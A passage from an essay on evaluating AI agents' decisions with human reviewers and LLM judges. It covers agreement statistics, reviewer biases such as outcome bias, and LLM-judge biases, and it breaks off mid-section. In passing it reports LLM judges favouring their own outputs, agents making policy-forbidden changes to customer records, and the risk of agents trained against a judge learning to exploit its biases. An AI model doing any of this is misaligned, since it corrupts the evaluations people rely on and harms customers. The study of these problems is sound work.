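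Many rubrics use graded marks or more than two reviewers, and other statistics suit them better.

| Statistic | Formula | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | p_o = matching verdicts / all verdicts compared | As a first look, alongside one of the others |
| Cohen's kappa | κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | Two reviewers, and verdicts with no order or only two values |
| Weighted kappa | κ_w = 1 − Σw_ij o_ij / Σw_ij e_ij | Two reviewers and ordered marks, such as 0 to 4 |
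| Krippendorff's alpha | α = 1 − D_o / D_e | Any number of reviewers, any kind of scale, and some scores missing |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | V(episodes) / (V(episodes) + V(reviewers) + V(residual)) | Numerical scores from two or more reviewers |

In weighted kappa, o_ij is the share of episodes that got mark i from one reviewer and j from the other, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is a penalty for the gap between the marks. A common penalty is the square of the gap, so on a scale from 0 to 4, a gap of four marks gets sixteen times the penalty of a gap of one. In Krippendorff's alpha, D_o is the average disagreement between scores of the same episode, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores in the set. Lin used the intraclass correlation for the exam judges. Some researchers leave V(reviewers) out of its formula, so differences in strictness don't lower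 the correlation as long as the reviewers' scores rise and fall together.

The choice matters in practice. Shi and colleagues used plain kappa for marks of 0, 1 or 2, so a 1 against a 2 counted as much as a 0 against a 2. For the readability of code, the two annotators' kappa was 0.000, although neither was ever more than one mark from the final reference label. (Kappa is exactly zero when one person gives everything the same mark, which may be what happened.)

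Agreement also depends on how different the agents are. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of benchmarks for long research answers, annotators agreed most when they compared the two most distinct systems. Reviewers who agree well when comparing a good agent with a terrible one may agree much less when comparing two good ones, which is often the comparison a developer needs.

### What averaging can fix

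If reviewers' errors are independent, some of them cancel when the evaluator averages the scores. The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts the gain:

ρ_k = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

where ρ₁ is the reliability of one reviewer's scores and ρ_k is the reliability of the average of k reviewers. If ρ₁ is 0.4, three reviewers give 1.2/1.8 ≈ 0.67 and five give 2.0/2.6 ≈ 0.77.

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), three of four trained human evaluators rated each of 60 one-sentence interpretations that language models had written of interview remarks. The reliability of the accuracy ratings was 0.545 for a single evaluator and 0.782 for the average of three. The formula gives the same result for three because the two calculations are algebraically the same. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the study used a version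 of the intraclass correlation that ignores differences in evaluators' strictness. The evaluators rotated, so a sentence that happened to get the stricter ones would have got a lower average.

An evaluator can also turn the formula round to find how many reviewers to hire. For a target reliability of 0.75, the number is

k = 3(1 − ρ₁) / ρ₁, rounded up.

*PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative drawing by language models, uses this rule. The table applies the rule to several measured reliabilities. The comparison is rough because the reliabilities were calculated with slightly different statistics.

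| What people rated | One reviewer | Average of three | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of interpretations (Han and colleagues) | 0.545 | 0.78 | 3 |
| Preservation of nuance (Han and colleagues) | 0.492 | 0.74 | 4 |
| Creativity of drawings, from earlier ratings cited in *PainterBench* | 0.39 | 0.66 | 5 |
| Mental-health replies, all criteria together (Jafari and colleagues) | 0.269 | 0.53 | 9 |
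| Mental-health replies, statement of the chatbot's limits (Jafari and colleagues) | 0.087 | 0.22 | 32 |

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of ρ₁. *PainterBench* ran a pilot on 30 drawings and planned for the low end of its estimate, which required 12 ratings per drawing, or 36,000 ratings per question for 3,000 drawings.

With a fixed budget, the evaluator has to choose between more reviewers per episode and more episodes. A study of school essays, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), found that a single human rater needed at least four essay prompts of each type to reach the study's target reliability, while two raters needed only two, so both designs took four readings per type. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) favoured more ratings per item for showing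 a statistically significant difference between AI systems. It also found that ignoring variation between raters makes differences look more significant than they should.

Reviewers who disagree about individual cases can still agree on which of two systems is better overall. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters agreed only moderately on their scores for simulated consultations, but all four scored the AI higher on average than the human audiologists. In 107 of the 115 pairs where the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI received the higher score. The result held no matter which rater's scores the researchers left out.

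However, removing one rater can't reveal a mistake that all four make. Suppose reviewer i's score is off by b + eᵢ, where b is an error that everyone shares and eᵢ is that reviewer's own. Averaging the scores of k reviewers divides the variance from the eᵢ by k but leaves b unchanged. If reviewers each take half a mark off the careful agent because they know the customer sent back a brick, their average is half a mark too low, whether there are three of them or three hundred. Agreement statistics don't reveal this either. When a shared error affects some episodes more than others, the intraclass correlation treats it as a real difference between the episodes, so reliability goes up.

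### Experts with different standards

The Spearman–Brown formula also assumes that reviewers are trying to measure the same thing. Jafari and colleagues argue that their three psychiatrists were trying to measure different things. All three were certified, had the same training session and saw the full rubric beside each reply, but the reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight criteria. By the convention the study follows, anything under 0.40 is poor.

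The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. On a scale from 1 to 5, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. A second gave 3s, 4s and 5s, and the first gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second had given a 4. In interviews afterwards, the first explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The second thought it was enough for the reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

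Krippendorff's alpha for this criterion was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as worse than chance. Alpha can be negative because some reviewers are stricter than others, even if they don't rank the replies in opposite orders. If one reviewer always gave 4 and another always gave 2, alpha would be close to −1 although neither had ranked any reply above another. The intraclass correlation was slightly positive, which suggests that the psychiatrists agreed a little about the replies, apart from the gap in strictness.

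Jafari and colleagues conclude that a larger pool would not resolve such disagreements, and that neither psychiatrist would defend a 3, the average of 4 and 2. They seem right about averaging, but part of the disagreement looks fixable. The strict psychiatrist was checking whether the reply stated that it came from an AI, which could have been a separate criterion in the rubric. The psychiatrists would presumably have agreed on that criterion nearly every time. They would still have disagreed about how much it mattered, but the evaluator can settle that openly when setting the weights.

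The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics. Their marks differed from their mean by an average of 0.598 points on replies that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 on replies about ADHD. The gap is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale, and three psychiatrists are too few to show how opinion is divided across the profession.

A shop can avoid much of this by writing down what it wants, since it has the authority to decide who gets a refund. But Im's annotators all had the same written policy, and they still agreed least about policy compliance.

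### What an adjudicated label records

*Adjudication* turns conflicting scores into one reference label. Im and the second annotator met to settle their disputes and resolved all of them, though they could have left some unresolved. On policy compliance, they had already agreed on 76 compliant episodes and 13 violations, and they disagreed on 31 episodes. The final labels have 83 compliant episodes and 37 violations, so the meeting must have settled 7 disputes as compliant and 24 as violations.

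In 24 of the 37 reference violations, one of the two annotators had read the whole record and called the episode compliant. An LLM judge that passes one of those episodes is marked as giving a false pass, although a careful human had reached the same verdict. The final total of 83 equals the stricter annotator's own count. That may be a coincidence, or that person's view may have mostly prevailed in the meeting. Im has released the original labels and the written reasons, so anyone can check.

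At the meeting before the second round, the annotators agreed that an episode complies with the policy if its final state does, even if the agent made mistakes along the way and then corrected them. This rule is clear, but it makes the score depend more on the result than on the decision. The careless agent that pays for the kettle without opening the record would probably count as compliant if the claim turned out to be valid.

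Shi and colleagues had a third annotator read the first two annotators' scores and reasons, inspect the work and set the final label. The first two had an average kappa of 0.341 with each other and 0.542 with the final label. The second figure is higher partly because the third annotator had read their scores. On the criterion of useful extra features in the software, the first two scored on average 0.70 marks below the final label on a scale from 0 to 2, so the final label for that criterion is largely one person's opinion.

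Adjudication forces a single answer even when more than one is reasonable. Suppose the kettle arrived on 1 March and the customer reports the fault on 31 March, but the shop's policy doesn't say whether the day of delivery counts towards the 30 days. Of a hundred reviewers, say 40 think only paying the refund is right, 20 think only refusing is right, and 40 would accept either. If the evaluator makes everyone choose, and 32 of the 40 who would accept either choose to refuse, refusing wins 52 to 48 and the label is "refuse". If those 40 split evenly, paying wins 60 to 40 and the label is "pay", even though the reviewers' opinions of the refund are the same in both cases.

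Guerdan and colleagues put this into a formula:

O = F(Eθ)

θ is the share of reviewers who hold each possible set of acceptable answers (only "pay", only "refuse", or both), E adds errors from inattention, F describes how people choose when they must pick one answer from their set, and O is the resulting share of votes. People and LLM judges may pick differently when both answers seem reasonable, so the judge that best matches the forced votes may not be the one that best matches which answers people find acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial models that rated online comments for toxicity. The judge chosen by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their own method.

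They propose asking reviewers for every answer they consider reasonable. A third option such as "maybe" also works if the instructions say to use it whenever both answers are defensible. The shop could then exclude the 31 March kettle case from its count of false passes and false fails, and rewrite the policy. However, the evidence comes from online comments, and the model assumes that all reviewers make mistakes at the same rate. A hurried reviewer might also call everything defensible, so the evaluator might ask for a reason.

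### Time, money and attention

Human review is slow and expensive. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, plans for 14,400 human judgments on up to twelve systems. At 25 judgments an hour, which the protocol calls conservative, the work would take an estimated 576 hours. *Qistas* could reduce this to about 360 hours by collecting fewer repeated answers, checking a smaller sample once agreement is good enough, and testing ten systems instead of twelve. At the same rate and an assumed wage of $30 an hour, having two people score a response would cost $2.40, about a thousand times what Im paid for a judge to read an episode twice.

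Agents' episodes take longer to score than single answers. The median transcript among Im's 120 labelled episodes had about 11,800 characters, or roughly 2,000 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need more than eight minutes to read it, plus time to read the policy. At the same speed, an average coding episode from Peng and colleagues' benchmark would take about two and a half hours. Few evaluators can have nine people read every episode, so in practice human pools score a sample.

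Large pools are feasible when the task is quick. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), people compared pairs of computer-generated speech samples in Indian languages. About 200 raters were needed to closely match the full-data ranking with five systems, and about 100 with seven. The order of the systems stabilized with fewer raters than their exact scores did. A pool large enough to show which of two agents is better may therefore be too small to show by how much.

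Each of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists gave 2,880 marks. Over that many, a reviewer's standards can drift, or slip when the reviewer is tired. An evaluator can check for both problems by shuffling the episodes and repeating some without telling the reviewer. The share of repeated episodes that get the same verdict is also the fair figure to compare with the 98.2% for Im's main judge.

Finally, reviewers paid by the episode can earn more by pasting the transcript into a chatbot and copying its answer. The supposedly human label then contains the chatbot's mistakes, and an LLM judge built on a similar model will seem more accurate than it is because it makes the same mistakes. Pasting a sealed rubric into the chatbot also discloses it to another company. Asking reviewers to quote the line in the record they based their verdict on helps a little, though a chatbot can do that too. Supervising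 reviewers while they work is safer, but it makes an already expensive method more expensive.

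## What biases each kind of scorer

Adding reviewers, or more votes from an LLM judge, does not cancel errors that all the scorers share, and these errors often come from a bias. The cleanest way to measure a bias is to give scorers two versions of the same work that differ only in the factor suspected of causing it. Researchers have tested both people and LLM judges this way, but rarely with the same material, so the evidence is often stronger for one kind of scorer than for the other.

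### Knowing how the decision turned out

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the scorer knows everything relevant that the decision maker knew. In the first of their 1988 experiments, Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician goes ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died.

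A patient's death can be evidence of something the physician knew or did badly, but Baron and Hershey also found outcome bias where this explanation was ruled out. It appeared when the patient made the decision, and when the decision was a bet on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. A man who chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 was rated 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. The result of the option he turned down also affected his rating. When he took the certain $200, people rated him 15.1 if the bet would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

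| Experiment | People | What they rated | Average gap between good and bad results | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | 0.70 | 12% |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, then the arguments for and against them | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case | 6 to 8% |
| 3 | 40 | Bets, by what the person won | 9.9 | 17% |
| 3 | 40 | Bets, by what the person would have won | 5.0 | 8% |
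| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions by a physician who does not operate | 0.5 to 5.3, depending on the case | 1 to 9% |

The second experiment tested whether a bad result draws attention to the arguments against the decision. It did for surgery that a physician chose but not for the other cases, so this can't be the whole explanation. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey kept only the ratings of people who said the outcome should not count, and the successful version still had the higher average rating in all six pairs of cases.

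Most of these gaps are modest, partly because each person saw both versions of a case. Many students in the first experiment said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated that experiment with 692 people online and compared different people's ratings of the two versions (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The effect was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, up from 0.21 to 0.53. It was still about 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

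Experts can also be biased by outcomes. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* reports a 2023 experiment with 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in Rotterdam. The supervisors scored trainees' reasoning in six ambiguous cases, and only the last sentence of each case said whether the patient did well or badly. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, where 5 or less means insufficient. Most of the supervisors' written feedback was about the process. A reviewer can therefore write sensible comments on how an agent decided and still take a mark off for a bad outcome.

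Giving reviewers a longer record may not reduce outcome bias. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* found outcome bias among physicians who read short cases, and suggests that fuller cases could increase it because clinicians would search them for signs that confirm the bad outcome. Reviewers could search an agent's transcript in the same way, since it contains many details.

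Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that shows an LLM judge the same agent decision once with a good result and once with a bad one. The closest test is in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which had about 2,000 people rate a decision to operate. They rated it higher when the operation succeeded than when it failed, even though the successful operation was riskier. *Twin-2K-500* then had GPT-4.1-mini answer as each of those people would. The model's answers all fell between "correct" and "clearly correct", with no significant difference between the success and failure versions.

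That is weak evidence that LLM judges are free of outcome bias. The model was imitating survey respondents, not applying a rubric, and its ratings were so close to the top of the scale that they had little room to differ. The ratings may also reflect a tendency to defer to doctors, since only 4% of the simulated people refused a vaccine that about 45% of the real people refused. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also found that simulated respondents lacked several human biases, including some framing and sunk-cost effects, but it too studied imitation.

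Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), adding irrelevant negative details made models disapprove more of other people's behaviour. A returned brick is also bad news that a scorer should ignore, but nobody has tested whether it has the same effect.

An LLM's training data can also include a result that nobody put in the prompt. According to a summary of *Seeing the goal, missing the truth*, GPT-5 scored the sentiment of an April 2023 transcript from First Republic Bank, which failed on 1 May. When the prompt included the purpose of the scores, the model used the later failure in its reasoning and gave −0.55. Without the purpose, it based its score on the transcript and gave 0.3. This is a single bank, but the same could happen with any well-known company, because the training data may include later events such as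 changes in its share price.

### Length and polish

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that fake references and rich formatting sway both people and LLM judges. The best-known bias of this kind in LLM judges is a preference for longer answers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a judge that answered without reasoning first was particularly susceptible to length bias, with an average consistency of 73.86 out of 100 on that test. The same judge was more robust to every bias tested, including order and identity, when it reasoned before giving its verdict.

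A preference for fluent writing matters most when bad decisions come with fluent explanations. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) compared versions of an advisory system that recommends interventions. One version recommended too many and gave long, confident explanations for them. The LLM judge ranked that version highest, although its decisions were the worst by the researchers' own standard. The study used one family of judges on one task, and the paper doesn't claim that the result generalises.

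In Lin's study of exam marking, a strict rubric seems to have removed the preference for longer answers. One model's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as the other's, but the two models' average scores differed by less than 0.01 of full marks. With both models at high reasoning effort, the one that wrote about 234 characters per answer outscored the one that wrote about 538. Longer answers to the same question did tend to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. Lin attributes this to content rather than length itself, because an answer that covers more of the required points is both longer and better. Most of these questions had official answers, so the result may not carry over to agents' decisions.

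### Scoring trades before the returns are known

*ValueBlindBench* tests LLM judges in a setting with no official answers. Chang and colleagues had four models make 250 trading decisions each across five market periods. For each decision, the model got 60 one-minute price readings, the state of its portfolio and a list of constraints, then chose trades and wrote a rationale. Three of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also served as judges and scored every rationale from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

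Before scoring, Chang and colleagues set thresholds for agreement between the judges, measured as the average weighted kappa across the three pairs. They would publish the result if the average was 0.4 or more, report it only as a finding about the method if the average was between 0.2 and 0.4, and make no claim if the average was below 0.2.

| Criterion | Average weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Coherence of the action | 0.935 |
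| Fit with the risk | 0.883 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 0.791 |
| Size of the position | 0.763 |
| Use of information | 0.604 |
| Awareness of constraints | 0.202 |
| Overall score | 0.717 |

Anyone who read only the overall figure, which is well above the threshold, would miss that the judges barely agreed on whether an agent had respected its limits on cash and borrowing. This criterion may matter most to a firm that has to obey such limits.

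Chang and colleagues also planted 100 control cases among the real ones. Fifty rationales were long, confident and wrong. The other fifty were correct, mentioned at least three features of the market in at most 60 tokens, and did not hedge. The long wrong ones averaged 1.44, so the judges did not reward confident padding. But the short correct ones averaged only 1.54, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary rationales.

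The planted rationales probably lost marks for what they left out. A text with no hedging, for example, can earn few marks under "handling of uncertainty". Chang and colleagues instead read the drop as a penalty for brevity that starts at around 60 tokens, but their own data make that doubtful. Gemini wrote fewer than 60 tokens in 211 of its 250 ordinary rationales, and GPT-5.5 in only 7, yet the two models' average scores differed by 0.009. If brevity alone lowered scores by 2.81 points, Gemini's average would have been more than two points lower. Chang and colleagues accept that they can't separate a penalty for the style from a penalty for not covering every criterion. Either way, the score is wrong as a measure of decision quality, because a shorter explanation doesn't make a trade worse.

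All three judges ranked Claude first among the four agents, and Claude stayed first when Chang and colleagues removed the Claude judge, so self-preference does not explain its lead. The judges disagreed about the order of the other three agents. The rank correlation between two judges was as low as 0.2, which, with four agents and the same one in first place, means the two judges put the other three in exactly opposite orders. Those three agents' average scores were less than 0.03 points apart, so Chang and colleagues declined to rank them. An evaluator with only one judge could easily have published an order that another judge would have reversed.

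More specific anchors also changed a ranking. Claude scored best on awareness of constraints when the anchors for that criterion were vague. Chang and colleagues rewrote them so that a 5 required the agent to show the arithmetic, checking its cash, position and borrowing against each limit. When GPT-5.5 rescored 120 rationales with the new anchors, the average fell by 0.42 points, the scores spread out more, and Qwen moved ahead of Claude. Claude had apparently earned some of its marks by writing about the constraints without doing the arithmetic. Only one judge used the new anchors, so the test doesn't show whether they would also make judges agree more.

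The study is a preprint from a company, Blossom AI, and covers only cryptocurrencies. The argument is about investments that take years to prove right, but a decision based on an hour of prices is closer to day trading. The study also had no human panel. Chang and colleagues defend this omission by arguing that expert judgment is a measurement that needs checking like any other, so it can't be treated as the truth.

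### Are experts just another instrument?

Good evidence supports part of that argument. The Rotterdam supervisors were experts, yet one irrelevant sentence moved their scores by a point. Some human panels would also have fallen short of Chang and colleagues' own thresholds. Im's two annotators would have passed on task correctness, but their kappa on policy compliance was in the range where no headline claim is allowed. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues would have failed outright when rating whether a chatbot made its limits clear.

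But the most informative part of *ValueBlindBench*, its planted controls, depends on human judgement. The controls reveal a fault in the judges only because someone decided in advance that the short rationales were correct and the long ones wrong. Agreement among the judges could not have revealed it, since all three marked the short rationales down. Someone outside the panel has to supply a standard at some point, and evaluators can at best choose cases where that standard is hard to dispute, such as whether a trade broke a cash limit.

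How much an expert's opinion can settle also depends on the question. Nobody can know today whether a five-year investment is wise, so a fund manager's opinion of it is uncertain too. But the shop decides whether it refunds a kettle on day 30, so if its managers agree on the answer, an LLM judge that disagrees is wrong. Chang and colleagues' claim fits the investment question much better than the refund question. They also didn't test it against a human panel, so their study can't show whether investment professionals would have marked down the short rationales as well.

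### Order of presentation

Presentation order affects LLM judges' decisions, but not always in the same direction. The news site DIGIT reports that in tests of several leading models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, the judges picked the second of two responses about 61% of the time. Changes in wording or labels shifted that by another 5 to 10%.

Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, found the opposite bias. They had 12 models answer 420 questions and score one another's answers from 1 to 10, first in a fixed order and then in a shuffled one. The model in the first slot scored 0.39 points higher with the fixed order than with the shuffled one, and no later slot lost more than 0.16. In the fixed order, each slot always held the same model, so the difference could partly reflect something about the first model's answers. Because the direction of the bias varies,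 an evaluator can't correct for order by subtracting a standard amount.

The order of the criteria in a rubric may affect a judge's scores even when it scores one episode at a time instead of comparing two. DIGIT describes tests in which judges tended to give lower marks to whichever trait they scored last, and were more lenient when they scored several traits together. For the shop's agent, moving "paid a claim that the policy refuses" from the top of the rubric to the bottom might change how often the judge applies it.

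There is less evidence about human reviewers. Baron and Hershey gave some people their cases in reverse order and found no order effect in the second and third experiments. But those people rated cases one at a time, so the result is weak evidence about reviewers who compare episodes side by side.

### Who made the decision

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own work higher than others would. Most of the 12 models that Margalit and colleagues tested did this even with the names hidden, though several showed almost no bias or were slightly harsh on themselves. On questions with known answers, the scores that models gave themselves correlated with their real accuracy at 0.538, compared with 0.904 for the scores they got from other models. Revealing the models' names raised some scores and lowered others.

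Hiding names may not fully prevent a model from favouring its own work, because it may recognise its own style. A model that scores itself higher than its peers score it isn't necessarily showing favouritism, since it may give every model high scores. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues studied a related problem, choice-supportive bias, across 19 models. An evaluator with this bias favours options it chose earlier, which matters when an agent reviews its own refund decisions before paying them.

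Lin found no family preference when the judges had a strict rubric. For both the GPT and the Claude judges, the scores given to the two families' answers differed by no more than about 0.01 of full marks. Lin had only one model from each family, so could not rule out the bias in general, but the result fits the one for length. A strict rubric leaves a judge less to decide, so its preferences have less effect on the score.

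People's names can matter as well as model names. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, describes a study in which LLMs compared pairs of equally qualified job candidates and more often chose the one with a female name. This preference did not appear when the models scored each résumé separately. Similarly, a judge might treat two customers with the same faulty kettle equally when it reads one episode at a time, but unequally when it compares them.

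### What the scorer expects

What human reviewers have heard about a system can affect how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people completed three tasks with one of six LLMs. Each person first read a page that described either the model they would use or a stronger or weaker one from the same company. Before using the model, people who expected a strong one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a weak one rated it at 4.79. Both groups' ratings became more realistic after the tasks, but the gap between them did not fully close.

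The quality of people's work depended on the model they actually used, not on its description. Their performance on the tasks didn't predict how their impression of the model changed, but their confidence working with it did, and so did whether it had met their expectations. The link with expectations is not very surprising, because a person who says the model did better than expected will almost inevitably raise their rating of it.

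These people were users who gave an overall impression, not trained reviewers who checked a record against a rubric, and the study used models as old as GPT-3.5. It is a strong reason to be wary of star ratings from the shop's customers and a weaker reason to be wary of scores from its support staff. The shop should still not tell staff that tomorrow's episodes come from the expensive new agent. An LLM judge probably has similar expectations, since visible names changed the models' scores in *Agents-as-Peers*, although the names could also have affected scores through self-preference or other associations.

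### Which remedies work for which bias

Telling scorers to ignore information is a weak remedy for bias. Even people who believe that outcomes should not count show outcome bias. For the model that had information about the failed bank, special instructions cut the bias by roughly 45%. Where possible, it is better to withhold the information from the scorer.

| Influence | Remedy | What the remedy leaves |
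|---|---|---|
| Known outcome | Cut the record off at the decision | Results that an LLM judge knows from its training |
| Length and polish | Official answers where they exist, otherwise anchors that name something checkable | Marks for covering every criterion |
| Order of responses | Score both orders, or shuffle | Less certain verdicts on close pairs |
| Order of criteria | Shuffle the criteria, or use one call for each | Higher cost |
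| Names and reputation | Hide who or what made the decision | Recognisable style |
| Self-preference | Exclude the agent's own model as a judge, and use several families | Errors that the families share |
| Expectations | Tell reviewers nothing about the agent | What they have already heard elsewhere |

*Counsel* (2026) shows how to hide an outcome from the scorer when it occurs within the episode. Its LLM judge scores each step separately, is given only the information the agent had at that step, and is not shown its own earlier verdicts. For the refund, the judge would be given the policy, the customer's message, the order record and the agent's choice to pay, but not the customer's thanks or the parcel. Human reviewers could read the same shortened record. The drawback is that a long episode takes many judge calls, plus a separate one for criteria about the whole episode.

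Hiding what an LLM judge learned in training is harder. Chang and colleagues removed dates and the names of events from their market data. They also compared decisions from before and after the end of the models' training data, and the average scores differed by only 0.009 points. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026) instead compares current models with GPT-2, a 2019 model trained further on labels from before 2020, so its scores can't reflect later events. But GPT-2 is also far weaker, so a difference between the scores may not be due to hindsight.

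Judging each pair of responses in both orders cancels position bias. Suppose two responses are equally good and a judge picks the second one shown 61% of the time, independently on each call. Across both orders, the judge picks the same winner twice in 2 × 0.61 × 0.39 ≈ 48% of cases, and each response wins half of those. The evaluator can count the rest as ties. A judge that always picked the second one shown would produce only ties, which would show that its preferences are worthless.

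Using judges from several model families keeps one model's biases from deciding the result. It didn't correct the scores of short, correct rationales, because every judge marked them down. Margalit and colleagues found that judges also differ in strictness, so every episode needs the same panel. Otherwise, an agent could score higher because its panel was lenient. How much a panel helps depends on the rubric. Lin's judges, which had official answers for most of the questions, were about as reliable in pairs as in groups of six.

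Planted controls can reveal any biases that remain. *BabelJudge* (2026) creates them by damaging a correct episode in one of nine ways, such as removing a step, cutting the episode off halfway, giving a tool the wrong inputs or padding the record with useless steps. The judge should prefer the original each time. The padded version directly measures the preference for length. *trajectory-judge* (2026) plants faults in the agent's process that leave its final reply unchanged, and pairs each faulty episode with a sound one. Without the pairing, a judge that fails every episode would seem to catch every fault.

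An agent's stated reasoning can also sway a judge, and a simple way to test for this is to remove it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) first deletes the agent's closing message, then everything the agent wrote, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool results. If the shop's judge passes a refund with the agent's text but fails it without, someone should check whether the text gave a valid reason for the refund or merely sounded reassuring.

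The shop could use the same method to run the missing experiment on outcome bias. It could take 50 refund episodes and write two endings for each, a good one in which the kettle comes back broken and a bad one in which the parcel contains a brick. The bias is the average score with the good ending minus the average with the bad one, as Baron and Hershey defined it. An LLM judge can score both versions in separate calls because the second call won't include the first. A human reviewer should see only one version of each episode, because remembering the other would hide part of the effect.

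Fifty control cases are enough to find a large bias but not a small one. If a judge gets all 50 right, its true error rate on such cases could still be nearly 6%, since a judge with that rate would make no mistakes in 50 cases about one time in twenty (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Controls also become less reliable if an agent trains against the judge they test, because the agent may learn to exploit a bias that no control tests for.

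## LLM judges and human reviewers on the same decisions

A comparison between an LLM judge and human reviewers is fair only if both score the same episodes with the same evidence and rubric, and the reviewers cannot see the judge's verdicts. It is easy to give them different evidence by mistake. In Im's customer-service study, some agents had a safeguard in which a second LLM checked each database change before the agent could make it. In one retail episode, this checker rejected a legitimate order change five times, mostly because it could not find confirmation of the order's status. The status appeared about 950 characters into the order record, but the program had passed on only the first 800. A person who read the whole record would have seen the status, so their disagreement with the checker would be due to the missing text.

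The result also needs a yardstick, because human reviewers don't always agree with one another. Suppose each reviewer gives the right verdict with probability r, a judge does so with probability q, and their errors are independent. Then

two reviewers agree with probability r² + (1 − r)²

the judge agrees with a reviewer with probability qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

If each reviewer is right on 90% of episodes (r = 0.9), two reviewers agree on 82% of them, and a perfect judge agrees with a reviewer on 90%. A judge that agrees with reviewers on 82% of episodes is therefore as accurate as they are.

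The human standard for a judge changes when researchers compare it with an adjudicated label instead of one person's verdict. If two people give yes-or-no labels and adjudicate only their disagreements, exactly one of them matches the final label in each disagreement, so their average match rate is (1 + raw agreement)/2. Im's two annotators agreed on task correctness in 84.2% of episodes, so on average they matched the final label in 92.1%. That figure is inflated because their own labels helped determine the final one. A reasonable human standard for this question is somewhere between 84 and 92%.

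### Forbidden changes to customers' records

Im's study is the closest of these comparisons to the refund example. Two agents, built on gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini, handled 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. They did each task three times under each of four arrangements of safeguards, which makes 2,160 episodes. Four scorers then passed or failed every episode:

- the benchmark's answer key
- an LLM judge that read the transcript
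- the same judge with the policy added to its prompt
- a simple rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, that checks whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change and left it alone when the task did not

Im's main judge, gpt-4.1-mini, repeated its own verdicts 98.2% of the time but matched the answer key on only 56.2% of episodes, because it passed about 96% of all episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the key failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the key passed. A scorer that passed every episode without reading it would have matched the key 53.4% of the time, less than three points below the judge. Two scorers that each passed 96% of episodes at random would agree about nine times in ten, so the 98.2% is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems.

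The answer key can be wrong too, so Im needed human labels. The annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each of the 120 sampled episodes: whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. They agreed on the third question in 75.0% of episodes. Im chose the sample to cover different kinds of disagreement between scorers, then weighted the percentages to represent all 2,160 episodes. The counts below are unweighted.

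In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent made a change when it should have made none, as with the cancelled reservation described earlier. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy in its prompt. Its input was limited to 12,000 characters, and 57 of the 120 transcripts were longer, so Im ran it again on the full transcripts. It then passed 10 without the policy and 11 with it. Eleven episodes are too few to estimate the judge's pass rate precisely. A judge that passed three quarters of such episodes would still pass all 11 about 4% of the time (0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.04).

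Judged by the boundary rule, agents without safeguards made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 episodes, 58 of them in the airline tasks. Im suggests this is because the airline policy has many more conditions under which the agent must refuse. The safeguards did not significantly reduce the number of episodes with forbidden changes.

### What a stronger judge changes

Im also gave the 120 full transcripts to two stronger models. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the human label on task correctness and how it scored three groups of episodes.

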